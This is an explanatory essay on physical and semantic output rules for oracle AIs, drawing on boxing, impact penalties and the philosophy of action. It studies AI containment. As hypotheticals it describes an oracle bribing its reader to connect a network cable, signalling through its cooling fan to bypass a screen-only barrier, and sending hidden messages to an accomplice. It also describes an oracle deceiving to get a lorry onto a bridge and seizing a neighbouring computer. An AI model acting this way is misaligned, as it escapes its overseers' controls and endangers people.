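# Physical and semantic rules for what an oracle AI may output

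## What an oracle AI is and what an output rule does

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence designed to affect the world only by answering people's questions. It does not move money, operate machinery or browse the internet, and people decide what to do with its answers. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

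The proposal responds to the worry that a system much more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future according to its goals, and that those goals might be flawed. Making sure that the goals are good has proved harder than researchers expected. An oracle seems to avoid this difficulty, because people would get the system's knowledge but take any actions themselves. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

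The idea still has advocates. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", a system explicitly trained to answer queries without becoming an agent, that is, without pursuing its own goals in the world. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, works on the same programme and describes its aim as building systems that only predict and never act.

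The designers of an oracle AI must define what it means for the AI to act "only by answering questions". A physical rule allows the AI to affect one specified device and nothing else. A semantic rule requires that whatever the AI outputs be an answer. A single word on a screen can satisfy both rules, but they restrict very different things and fail in different situations.

### The box, the output channel and the reader

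Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with other designs, which Katja Grace summarises for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as an oracle already, since it is superhuman within its narrow field. He also holds that each design could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve. An oracle that supplies the blueprint of a machine has done much of what a genie would do by building it. Restricting the AI to answers therefore limits how it can affect the world, but sets no obvious limit on how large the effect can be.

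To hold the AI to that route, designers put it in a box, a set of physical and software barriers that separate it from the rest of the world. A commentary on Bostrom's book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes a typical AI as having a sensor that takes in information, a processor that works on it, and an actuator through which the system acts, for instance by showing text on a screen or trading shares. Boxing restricts the sensor and the actuator. Physical containment removes robot arms and similar devices and shields the hardware against stray radio signals. Informational containment restricts what flows in and out, for instance by cutting the internet connection. In its most extreme form, the AI receives questions by teletype and can reply only "yes" or "no".

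Even that AI is in causal contact with the outside world because, according to LessWrong, an oracle has at least one channel for questions and one for answers. The output channel, such as a screen, is the only route by which the designers intend the AI to affect anything outside the box. The reader is the person who sees the output and may believe it or act on it, so readers are also a route of influence. Sealing the output channel too would make the oracle useless, because nobody could learn anything from it. Someone therefore has to decide what may pass through the channel.

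An output rule specifies what the AI may do through its output channel but not otherwise. A physical rule defines this in terms of physical quantities and places, such as the brightness of pixels, while a semantic rule defines it in terms of meaning, such as "answer the question truthfully".

### Capability control and motivational control

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the methods for keeping an oracle safe into two kinds. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and the standard example is confining it to a box. Motivational control shapes what the AI tries to do, for example by making answering questions its only goal.

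Bostrom's later book keeps the division but renames the second family "motivation selection". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) tabulates his version. Besides boxing, its capability control methods include incentives that make the AI depend on rewards humans control, "stunting" (slow hardware or poor data), and tripwires that shut the system down when it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection includes programming ethical principles directly and what Bostrom calls domesticity, teaching the AI to behave within set constraints. An AI whose goal is to answer questions and leave everything else alone would be domestic in this sense.

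Engineers design a barrier to hold whatever the AI's goals are, so it is most useful when they distrust those goals. A well-chosen goal should keep the AI harmless even if the barrier has an unnoticed hole. Bostrom doubts that barriers are enough by themselves. According to IEET, he thinks physical containment could have subtle weaknesses and give its builders a false sense of security, and he considers perfect isolation virtually impossible once any human deals with the system. But goal-based methods require engineers to specify an idea like "answering a question" accurately to a machine, which physical barriers do not.

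An output rule can be physical or semantic. Both kinds may be written in the same words, so it is easy to overlook how much their tasks differ.

### The bridge example

Suppose an oracle runs on a computer in a locked, shielded room with no network connection. One cable brings in questions from a keyboard outside, and another carries answers out to a small screen. An engineer who has to approve a heavy transport types, "Will the bridge carry a 40-tonne lorry?" The screen shows YES.

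The screen is the output channel and the engineer is the reader. What happened has several correct descriptions, running from changes in the brightness of some pixels to a claim about a bridge, and an output rule could use any of them. Two candidates stand far apart:

- Change only the pixels of this screen.
- Give an answer to the question.

Both rules are deliberately crude, and the oracle obeys both in the case as described. It is easy to change the case so that the oracle obeys only one. If it uses the screen to offer the engineer money for plugging in a network cable, it has changed only pixels but has not answered the question. If it leaves the screen dark and varies the speed of a cooling fan to hum the word "yes", it has answered the question but broken the pixel rule.

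Combining the physical and semantic rules into one that tells the oracle to answer the question using only the screen is sensible, but it leaves open who or what applies each half of the rule, and how.

### Three jobs for an output rule

An output rule may describe a barrier that engineers build, serve as a term in the AI's goal or in the reward developers use to train it, or give outsiders a test for judging an output. Nearly the same wording can easily shift from one of these uses to another, as an exchange in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) shows. In this essay by Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, an imagined proposer first suggests a solid box, so that the AI can affect the world only by talking to people. Yudkowsky objects that the box may leak and that people are not secure systems. The proposer then turns nearly the same words into a goal: the AI shall aim to have no effects on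 the world except through how it answers questions. This sounds like a minor repair, but the words must now define what the AI aims for rather than describe a barrier around it.

**As a barrier**, a rule has to specify something that a mechanism can enforce, and the pixel wording does this well. Engineers can remove all unnecessary cables, shield the room, and place a simple circuit before the screen that passes on only brightness values. These parts work without interpreting what the output means, so they also let through a false YES or an offer of money.

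No such hardware exists for a rule that the oracle may only output answers. A filter that passed answers and blocked everything else would have to understand the question and recognise which displays respond to it. For open-ended questions, that would take a second, very capable AI, which somebody would then have to trust.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove a related limit on barriers that work by predicting consequences. Suppose a procedure could always decide whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I and then does something known to be harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I, so the procedure would also decide whether any program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide that, so no general harm detector can exist.

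The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it does not rule out every check on an oracle's output. A circuit that compares a finished display with two permitted patterns, one for YES and one for NO, can always accept or reject it, because the circuit checks only the display and does not have to predict what the program behind it will do. The proof does count against a barrier rule of the form "let through whatever is harmless" if the designers hope for a checker that never errs on any program. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate checks with a small rate of error.

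**As a goal**, the pixel wording goes wrong almost at once. Taken as a permission, it gives the AI no reason to prefer YES to NO, or either to a blank screen. Taken as a prohibition on all other effects, it asks for something impossible. Yudkowsky's proposer wants to assign infinite negative utility (utility being the number that a goal-directed system tries to make large) to any effect outside the legitimate channel. Yudkowsky replies that thinking is itself physical. Electrons move, a hard drive spins, and the drive's gravity shifts objects outside the room by tiny distances. Write p for the probability that an action has some outside effect, and u for its value if it has none. The expected utility of the action is then

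(1 − p) · u + p · (−∞),

which is minus infinity whenever p is greater than zero. Every course of action open to a physical computer has such a p. All of them come out equally and infinitely bad, and the goal no longer tells the AI what to do.

The proposer objects that movements so small do not count. Yudkowsky answers that chaotic processes can amplify them, as with the butterfly and the hurricane, but admits that the result may not be easy to control. An engineer who builds a barrier can usually ignore an effect that the AI cannot steer, since the AI cannot use it to send a message or carry out a plan. A goal that forbids all effects would rule out even these, unless the designers specified which effects count and how heavily. The phrase "only the pixels" was attractive because it seemed to spare them that work.

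The instruction "Give an answer to the question" gives a goal-directed system something to aim at, but it is incomplete because "NO" would also count as an answer, and it doesn't limit how the system gets one. Yudkowsky imagines a naive version that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easily answered questions. LessWrong describes an oracle that turns all matter outside its box into computing hardware so that it can answer more accurately. Both examples assume a system that searches hard for ways to score well, and not everyone agrees that an oracle must work this way. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed a machine that only uses incoming data to update a huge probability distribution, which people then inspect. It would not try to obtain more data or form subgoals. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent version would have to infer and run arbitrary programs to model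 the world, some of them possibly dangerous, and said he was very doubtful of any passively safe superintelligence.

Bengio and colleagues agree with the commenter about the aim, but they accept that even a question-answering oracle may count as an agent that acts indirectly on its surroundings, and that agency might emerge unintentionally in training. If they succeed, the system will have no goal that a rule could be part of. The rule would instead shape the system through training, as part of the score developers use to adjust it. Someone would still have to decide which outputs score well, and would therefore still have to choose between pixels and answers.

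**As a test**, a rule can draw on human judgement. A second engineer looking at the screen can see, without a theory of meaning, that YES answers the question and "Bridges are among the oldest human structures" does not. The pixel wording would pass both displays, along with any other picture, so she can't use it to check whether the oracle did what people built it for. It is more useful to a security auditor who wants to know whether anything besides the screen changed, but the auditor needs instruments and has to decide in advance which quantities to measure.

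Suppose the bridge will fail at 30 tonnes. YES still answers the question, but the answer is false. To catch this, the test must require a true answer, and the second engineer must redo the load calculation. She can do that for a bridge, but if a question is beyond any human expert, she may be able to confirm that the output is an answer without being able to tell whether it is right. The test must also happen before the lorry sets off, or it protects nobody on the bridge. If she checks each display before the first engineer sees it, her test becomes part of the barrier, and she becomes a reader herself.

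None of the jobs covers everything people might want from a safe oracle. Bostrom points out, in Grace's summary, that someone could misuse an oracle that works as intended. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) formalize one version of this problem in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They model an AI that gives public advice to two opponents, a defender and an attacker, in a broad class of games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the advice always enables the defender to work out her best strategy, and the attacker can compute at least as well as she can, then he can always work out his best strategy too. All of this advice could be correct. An output rule governs what comes through the channel, but the harm here depends on who reads it.

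Designers still have to choose which level of description to use for each job. The pixel wording worked as a barrier but was useless as a goal, while the answer wording suited a human judge but gave engineers no way to build a barrier. There are also levels in between, such as a list of permitted strings, and both crude wordings can be made more exact. Most of the AI systems that companies deploy in 2026 are agents, which run code, send messages and use other software, so their designers need rules for many channels and for how those channels combine. It is much easier to see which difficulties come from the wording of the rule in an oracle setup with one question, one screen and one reader.

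## One output under several descriptions

When the screen in the bridge example shows YES, the oracle does something that fits at least seven descriptions:

1. It changes the voltages in the cable to the screen.
2. It turns certain pixels white.
3. It displays the string YES.
4. It asserts that the bridge will carry the lorry.
5. It answers the engineer's question.
6. It convinces the engineer.
7. It sends the lorry across the bridge.

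A physical rule describes outputs as voltages and pixels. A symbolic rule lists permitted strings, whatever they mean, and a semantic rule describes outputs as assertions and answers. Convincing the engineer and sending the lorry are effects that happen beyond the screen. If all seven descriptions fit a single act, a rule that permits the act under one of them may seem to permit it under the rest. Philosophers have argued since the late 1950s about how many acts there are in such cases, though they were discussing people, not machines.

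### One act with many descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe describes a man who moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water into the supply of an inhabited house. He moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the inhabitants. Anscombe concludes that these are four descriptions of one action.

Each description depends on circumstances that the previous one leaves out. Moving an arm amounts to operating a pump only if the hand is on the handle, and replenishing the supply amounts to poisoning only if there is poison in the water. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry explains that the descriptions have an order, which we can find by repeatedly asking "Why?" The man is moving his arm to pump water, and he is pumping water to replenish the supply.

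Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, agrees with Anscombe. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one act. He argues for this with the case of a queen who moves her hand so that poison runs into the king's ear. If killing the king were a further act, she would still have something to do after moving her hand. But she has nothing left to do, and the poison only has to take effect. The king's death is a separate, later event caused by what she did.

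The same distinction applies to the oracle. On Davidson's view, changing the voltages and convincing the engineer are the same act, which is over once the signal has gone down the cable. That act causes two further events, the pixels turning white and the engineer changing her mind.

Davidson borrows the term "accordion effect" from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who observed that we can shrink a person's action to a minimum or stretch it to include its effects. For example, we can say that Jones turned the key, opened the door, startled Smith, or killed Smith. Davidson thinks this is slightly wrong, because an event that lasts longer can't be the same event. In his version, only the description of the act gets longer. So if an oracle changes some voltages, thereby displaying YES and convincing the engineer, these are three descriptions of one act.

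The accordion effect has limits. In Davidson's example, Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith also acts intentionally. We would not conclude that Jones shot Clifford, and Davidson leaves open whether we should say that Jones killed him. In the bridge example, the engineer decides to approve the transport and a driver decides to set off. "It sends the lorry across the bridge" is therefore a doubtful description of what the oracle did, even if the oracle caused the lorry to cross.

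Davidson also restricts the accordion effect to agents. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did. For Davidson, an agent is someone whose act is intentional under at least one description. An oracle without goals, which Bengio and colleagues hope to build, might be more like the bat. Its designers would still have to care about its effects, since the white pixels would still change the engineer's mind.

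### Many acts, each generated by another

Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), counts acts differently. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of philosophy seminar notes, reconstructs his reasoning. Saying that someone performs an act ascribes a property to that person. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, because people sometimes flip a switch without turning on a light. So they are different acts, even when a person does both with one finger movement.

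Goldman then has to explain why such acts are so closely connected. His answer is that one act generates another, and he distinguishes four ways in which this happens:

- **Causal generation:** the act has an effect that qualifies the agent as having done something more. The oracle changes the voltages, the pixels light up, and so it has lit the pixels.
- **Conventional generation:** a rule or custom makes one act count as another. White pixels in a certain shape count as the word YES.
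- **Simple generation:** some other fact about the situation is enough. Goldman's example is a man who jumps 18 feet and thereby outjumps a rival who managed 15. Displaying YES is giving a correct answer if the bridge is in fact strong enough.
- **Augmentation generation:** the further act is a fuller version of the original one, such as displaying YES in large letters at noon.

Goldman argues that the one-act view gives the wrong results about causes. John's pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off, but it sounds false to say that his killing Smith did. It sounds equally false to say that the oracle's convincing the engineer caused the pixels to light up. Anscombe, in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, replies that this sounds odd because of timing. Nobody had died when the gun fired, so "killing" was not yet a true description of the act. It sounds fine to say that the act which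 turned out to be the killing caused the gun to fire.

Goldman also relies on the word "by". The oracle convinces the engineer by displaying YES, but it doesn't display YES by convincing her. A one-way relation can't hold between a thing and itself, so Goldman concludes that there must be two acts. Anscombe answers that the American president is commander-in-chief by being president, and not president by being commander-in-chief, yet nobody infers that these are two people. "By" also covers very different connections. *An Analysis of the ‘by’-locution* (Bennett 1995) gives the examples of a man who signalled by waving his arm and a woman who rescued a village by diverting a flood. A convention connects the wave to the signal, while cause and effect connect the diversion to the rescue.

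Beardsley (1975), in *Actions and Events*, takes a position in between. He treats two acts as distinct when one causally generates the other, and as identical in Goldman's other three kinds of case. On his view, lighting the pixels, displaying YES and answering the question are one act, because only conventions and circumstances separate them. Changing the voltages and convincing the engineer are two further acts.

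Ordinary intuition may not settle which of these counts is right. Ulatowski tested both accounts in experiments and found that people distinguish actions differently depending on whether the outcome is morally good or bad. If that holds for the oracle, people might count its acts one way when the lorry arrives safely and another way when the bridge collapses. A rule that designers write in advance should not depend on intuitions that vary with the outcome.

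### Does permission for the pixels cover the persuasion?

Suppose the designers permit the oracle to change the pixels of its screen. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. In the bridge example, the oracle's lighting the pixels is the same act as its persuading the engineer.
2. The rule permits the oracle to light the pixels.
3. If a rule permits an act under one description, it permits the act under every description that is true of it.
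4. Therefore, the rule permits the oracle to persuade the engineer.

The argument does not depend on the answer being true or the persuasion being fair, so if it works, the pixel rule also permits every lie and bribe that can be shown on the screen.

Goldman would reject the claim that lighting the pixels and persuading the engineer are the same act. So would anyone who accepts the thesis of *Agents and Their Actions* that actions aren't events, at least if the claim is that the two acts are a single event. Maher, in *Action Individuation*, offers a reason that bears more directly on rules. He holds that an action's normative features, such as what licenses it and what it licenses in turn, distinguish it from other actions. If he is right, we can't infer that both acts are permissible from the fact that they are identical, because we would need to know what the rule licenses before we could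 tell whether they are identical.

But denying the identity doesn't help the designers much. A defender of the argument can accept Goldman's whole theory and reach the same conclusion by saying that lighting the pixels *generates* persuading the engineer, and that permission for an act extends to whatever the act generates. Both versions of the argument assume a rule about how far permission extends, and neither way of counting acts implies that rule.

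When designers write a rule that permits the oracle to light the pixels, the oracle has not yet displayed anything, so they are permitting a kind of thing to do rather than a particular act. Hornsby separates the one action a person performs from the several things she does in performing it, such as flipping the switch and turning on the light. Davidson makes a similar point about wanting to turn on the light, which any number of possible actions would satisfy. Lighting pixels and persuading engineers are different kinds of thing to do, since an engineer might read YES and not believe it. Permission for one kind is therefore not permission for the other, even when a single act belongs to both. The defender can reply that permission for a kind covers every instance of it, including the instances that persuade somebody, but that reply again assumes that permission holds under every true description.

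That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Some facts about an act hold however we describe it. As Anscombe puts it, "What happens happens under every description that is true of it". But whether an act is intentional depends on the description. In Davidson's example, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, and that man is Polonius, but Hamlet does not intentionally kill Polonius. Permission and obligation seem to depend on the description too. Goldman describes a man who owes two dollars to a collector of two-dollar bills and pays with a two-dollar bill when two one-dollar bills would have been enough. Anscombe sees no difficulty in this case, because the man did what he owed under one description, and under another he did something kind that he had no obligation to do.

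*Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) describes a criminal trial, taken from a newspaper, that shows how courts handle such cases. A man had strangled a woman, and a psychiatrist testified that in the man's mind the killing could have been an act of kindness. The prosecutor answered that "the kindness was the killing", accepting, at least for the sake of argument, that there was a single act and that it was kind. The law allows people to be kind, but that did not make this killing legal, and the court convicted the man of murder.

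A permission can therefore be read in two ways. On the *whole-act reading*, it permits the act under every description that fits it. On the *as-described reading*, it permits the act only as a lighting of pixels, and another rule may still forbid it as a lie. The argument needs the whole-act reading, but ordinary rules mostly fit the as-described reading. For example, permission to practise the piano at home isn't permission to wake the neighbours, even when practising is certain to wake them.

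Under the as-described reading, rules can conflict over a single act. If a second rule forbids deceiving the engineer, and displaying YES would deceive her, then one rule permits the display and the other forbids it. Designers have to add that a prohibition under any description outweighs a permission under another, as the court in effect did. They also have to write the prohibitions, because the pixel rule contains none about content.

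Taken strictly, the as-described reading is also too narrow. Permission to answer the question is useless unless it includes permission to change some voltages and light some pixels. But it need not cover every way of answering. An oracle that hums "yes" with its cooling fan also answers the question, and the designers never meant to allow that.

Designers cannot always choose which reading applies. If a barrier checks only brightness values, letting a signal through also allows everything that signal amounts to in the circumstances. The barrier therefore implements the whole-act reading, even if its designers intended the narrower permission.

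A rule that serves as a goal gives designers more options, because a system can aim at an act under one description and not under another. Anscombe thinks this is true even of animals without language. A bird that lands on a twig smeared with sticky lime meant to land on the twig but not on the lime. Similarly, two oracles might both display YES. One aims to answer the question, and the engineer's belief is a by-product. The other aims to get the lorry onto the bridge and displays YES for that purpose. Inspecting the screen could not distinguish them, because their pixels are identical, but the second would have displayed YES even if the true answer had been no.

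An oracle that isn't scheming can also be dangerous. Anscombe considers a version of the pump story in which the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. She concludes that this answer does not make the poisoning intentional in her sense, then asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by what he says. The inhabitants drink the same water whatever he intends. A goal that rules out only intended harm would let an oracle give an answer that it expects to kill people, as long as killing them was not part of its aim.

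### Saying, answering and convincing

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker performs in a single utterance, and his distinctions help designers say which description a rule is about. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he called the act of producing certain words with a certain meaning the *locutionary* act. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does *in* saying those words, such as answering, warning or promising. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them, such as convincing or frightening somebody. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!" His illocutionary act is urging his hearer to shoot, and if he persuades him, that is a perlocutionary act.

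Austin also divided the locutionary act into making noises, uttering words of a language, and using those words with a definite sense and reference. This division matches the lower part of the oracle's list quite closely, with pixels in place of noises.

| What the oracle does | What connects it to the line above | Place in Austin's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the voltages | (starting point) | none |
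| Turns pixels white | cause and effect in the screen | like making noises (locutionary) |
| Displays YES | the shapes of letters | uttering a word (locutionary) |
| Asserts that the bridge will carry the lorry | English, and the wording of the question | meaning something (locutionary) and putting it forward as true (illocutionary) |
| Answers the question | the fact that the engineer asked it | illocutionary |
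| Convinces the engineer | cause and effect in the engineer | perlocutionary |
| Sends the lorry across | decisions by the engineer and the driver | perlocutionary at most |

Austin held that convention fixes which illocutionary act a speaker performs, while a perlocutionary act depends on what happens to the hearer. He thought an illocutionary act also requires some response, since a speaker has not warned people who neither hear nor understand him, but they need not believe him. An engineer who reads YES and understands it has received an answer, even if the engineer distrusts it. Beardsley's way of counting acts also separates answering from convincing, because answering depends on conventions and convincing depends on causes.

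The rule "Give an answer to the question" limits the oracle to one type of illocutionary act, so it excludes offers, orders and threats but not a false YES. It does not specify what effects the oracle may bring about by answering. A designer could try to forbid convincing as well, but an oracle that never convinced anyone would be useless to the engineer.

A single display can also perform two illocutionary acts. If the bridge is weak and the screen shows NO, the oracle answers the question and may also be warning the engineer. Nobody would object to the warning, but on the as-described reading, permission to answer does not settle whether the oracle may also warn. If the designers want to allow warnings but not offers, they have to say so.

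### Why patterns and answers do not match one to one

The same answer can appear as many different pixel patterns, so designers can't translate a semantic rule into a physical one by assigning each answer a single pattern. Suppose a screen is 20 pixels wide and 8 high, and each pixel is either black or white. If every letter is 5 pixels wide and 7 high, with a gap of one pixel between letters, then YES takes up 17 by 7 pixels and fits on the screen in 4 × 2 = 8 positions. It can be white on black or black on white, which makes 16 patterns. The engineer would still read the word if any one of the 160 pixels were faulty, so she would accept 16 × 161 = 2,576 patterns as the same answer. Lower-case letters, a tick or the word "Sure" would add more. An English-speaking reader would take all of these to mean the same thing in this situation, but no single arrangement of pixels is common to them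 all.

The same physical output can also have different meanings. If the engineer had asked, "Will the bridge collapse under a 40-tonne lorry?", the same white pixels would have meant the opposite. If she had been testing the screen without asking anything, they would have meant nothing about the bridge. And if the oracle and an accomplice had agreed that YES means "start tonight", the oracle would have used the same display both to answer her question and to give the accomplice an instruction.

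An oracle's answer depends on both the pattern on the screen and the circumstances, including the question, the language and any private agreements. Many patterns give the same answer in the same circumstances, and a single pattern gives different answers when the circumstances change. A checker therefore cannot determine the answer from the pattern alone, however precisely they measure the pixels.

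Designers can avoid part of this problem by fixing the circumstances. If they know that the engineer will ask the next question in English and that it calls for a yes or no, they can list the patterns that count as answers.

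## Permitting physical changes: "light up these pixels"

People can apply a physical rule, such as "light up these pixels and change nothing else", without knowing what a sentence is or what makes one true, because the rule is about brightness at certain places, not meaning. Two technicians with light meters will agree on whether a pixel was white. Engineers can also enforce the rule without understanding the oracle's mind, because good shielding stops a radio signal regardless of why it was sent.

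Developers already use related rules for AI agents that operate software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, a guard outside the model that grants each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls that are hard to reverse.

### The rule as a formula

We can describe the world at time t by a very long list of variables x₁(t), x₂(t) and so on, such as the brightness of each pixel, the temperature of the room and the position of the lorry. Let S be the set of variables that the oracle may change. For every variable xᵢ outside S, and at every later time t, the pixel rule requires

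xᵢ(t) with the oracle on = xᵢ(t) with the oracle off.

Designers who write the rule this way don't have to list forbidden acts, because it forbids any effect they forgot to mention.

Taken literally, however, it also forbids the oracle to inform anybody. The state of the engineer's brain and the position of the lorry are outside S, and both change when she reads YES. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, offer a way round this. They imagine that the signal that turns the AI on has to pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. If the gas blocks the signal, a separate device sends out a random message instead. Now fix the message, O, and compare the worlds in which the AI produced O with the worlds in which the device happened to produce the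 same O. The penalty for having an impact is

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O) |,

where V_w is the list of values that the chosen variables take in a possible world w, and P is the AI's own estimate of a probability. If O is YES, the engineer approves the transport in both sets of worlds, so the crossing adds nothing to R. If the oracle also unlocks the door of its room, the door is open only in the worlds with X, and R rises.

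This is close to the intent behind the pixel rule. It closes the other routes out of the box but, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, does nothing to make the message itself safe.

### How much one frame can carry

An ordinary screen has 1920 × 1080 = 2,073,600 pixels. At 24 bits of colour per pixel, one frame holds 49,766,400 bits, while a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit. The pixel rule permits every possible frame, and the number of possible frames, 2 to the power of 49,766,400, has almost 15 million digits. Someone with a good camera and a decoding program could extract about 6.2 million characters of plain text from a single frame at 8 bits per character, or roughly a million English words. At 60 frames per second, the screen puts out almost 3 gigabits every second.

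Designers can reduce how much the oracle can communicate, still using a purely physical rule, by replacing the screen with a single lamp that is either lit or dark. The lamp carries one bit per question, as long as the oracle can't also choose when to light it. This limit gives the oracle less room to persuade the engineer of things she never asked about, but it doesn't restrict what she does with the answer, and one bit is enough to lead her to send a lorry onto a weak bridge.

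### Why no computer can leave everything else alone

Yudkowsky objects to the second half of the rule, that nothing outside S may change, because thinking is itself physical. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he estimates that a spinning hard drive can move things outside the room by neutron diameters. A neutron is less than two millionths of a billionth of a metre across, but effects this small are hard to dismiss because they can grow quickly.

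AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* considers a ball bouncing between three round disks. After 12 bounces, an atom-sized uncertainty in the ball's position has grown as large as the disks. If the disks are 5 centimetres across, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 500 million, or 5.3 per bounce. A neutron is some 60,000 times smaller than an atom, but at the same rate a neutron-sized disturbance needs only about seven more bounces to grow as large as the disks.

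Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, extends this point beyond the Earth. He writes that the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes if the plant in his back garden had been of a different species, or even if he had only thought of a different name for it.

So whatever the oracle does, almost every variable outside S eventually differs from what it would have been. A goal that every action violates equally can't favour one action over another. Arbital's *Low impact*, a reference page on AI alignment, describes how developers could fail to foresee this problem. An AI in training might have a simple model of the world, in which each action affects only a few things, so it would avoid side effects as intended. If it later learned that every action affects everything, all its options would carry the same maximum penalty. It would then behave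 as if there were no penalty, possibly after it had become too intelligent for people to shut down.

### From a ban to a price

An infinite penalty fails in a similar way, because every action has some chance of a forbidden effect and is therefore infinitely bad. The designers could tell the oracle to compare these chances first and choose the action with the smallest. If displaying YES had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of causing a forbidden effect and building a radio transmitter had a chance of one half, the oracle would then prefer the display. But it would put all its effort into reducing 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻³¹ and none into answering the question about the bridge.

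An impact measure can also be infinite by accident. Armstrong and Levinstein considered measuring impact with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The probability that the AI is on is 1 given X and 0 given ¬X, so the divergence is infinite no matter what the AI does.

If a forbidden effect carries a finite penalty c, an action that brings a reward u and has a probability p of causing that effect is worth u − p · c. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the oracle is right 90% of the time. Taking over a neighbouring computer would raise its accuracy to 99%, an expected gain of 0.09. A penalty of 1 for the takeover deters it. But if the designers later raise the value of a correct answer to 100 and leave the penalty at 1, the expected gain becomes 9, which exceeds the penalty, so the oracle takes over the computer.

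Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form as U = u − μR, where u is the reward for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the weight given to that penalty. They put an upper limit on u so that an enormous gain cannot justify an enormous R. A good value for μ is still hard to find. Designers could start with a very high μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it in steps until the AI does something useful. But they warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps, then skip the useful range and become dangerous at the next one.

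Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to set the price so high that no task is ever worth it. The AI has five goals with weights α₁ to α₅, in descending order: to defer to people, to keep its off switch working, to tell the truth, to have little impact, and to do its task. The task reward always lies between −B and B, so the most that the AI can gain from the task is 2B · α₅. If c is now the smallest penalty that any impact can incur, the condition

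α₄ · c > 2B · α₅

guarantees that no task gain can outweigh any impact. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, for example, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅. But the condition requires that there *is* a smallest penalty. If impacts can be as slight as the pull of a moving electron, c can be as close to zero as you like, and no finite ratio of weights is large enough. The designers still have to decide which effects are too small to count.

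### Setting a threshold

The simplest fix is to let each variable outside S change by some small amount. Barriers are normally engineered this way. Designers specify how much radio power may reach the outer wall, and technicians measure it, without needing to trace its effects as far as the sun.

A threshold doesn't work as a goal that covers all later times, because small effects grow past it. It also requires measuring very different changes on a common scale. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review an example in which an AI finds that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing all humans would be trivial in comparison. A single physical scale would therefore make the AI prioritize the planets' orbits over human lives.

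Armstrong and Levinstein propose to track millions or billions of broad quantities instead, including the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The quantities should be varied enough that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They don't need to be very well defined. "The closing numbers" could just be the signal on a particular wire, whatever it means, so the rule remains physical in form.

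But people have to choose the quantities, and they choose them by importance. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their aim is "no important impact", since it hardly matters if the president's atoms are a little to the left of where they would have been. The AI can still follow the resulting list without the concept of importance, which is an advantage over a goal such as "do nothing important" that it would have to interpret for itself.

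The list protects only the quantities on it. Armstrong concedes in an earlier post that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing the measured quantities. A commenter there objected that the penalty itself gives the AI a reason to seek power. The AI might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and keep every listed quantity at the value it would have had without the AI.

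### Counting only foreseeable effects

Perhaps an oracle should be penalized only for effects that it can predict. Armstrong suggests estimating the probability of an outcome with the AI present and with it absent, then taking the difference. Suppose a hurricane hits a certain coast in 10% of years, and the heat from the oracle's processor disturbs the weather so much that whether a hurricane hits in the year with the oracle is independent of whether one hits in the year without it. The probability of a hurricane is 10% in both cases, so the difference is zero. If we compared the outcomes themselves, they would differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and the oracle would be penalized for storms that it can neither foresee nor steer. Comparing probabilities works because, as AI Impacts notes, the statistics of a chaotic system can remain predictable even when particular outcomes aren't.

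The repair makes the rule depend on what the AI knows, so the same movement of electrons may be permitted for one oracle and forbidden for another that knows more. Arbital asks whether such a rule would allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. It wouldn't if death rates were among the listed quantities, since the AI could foresee a rise in deaths without knowing who would die.

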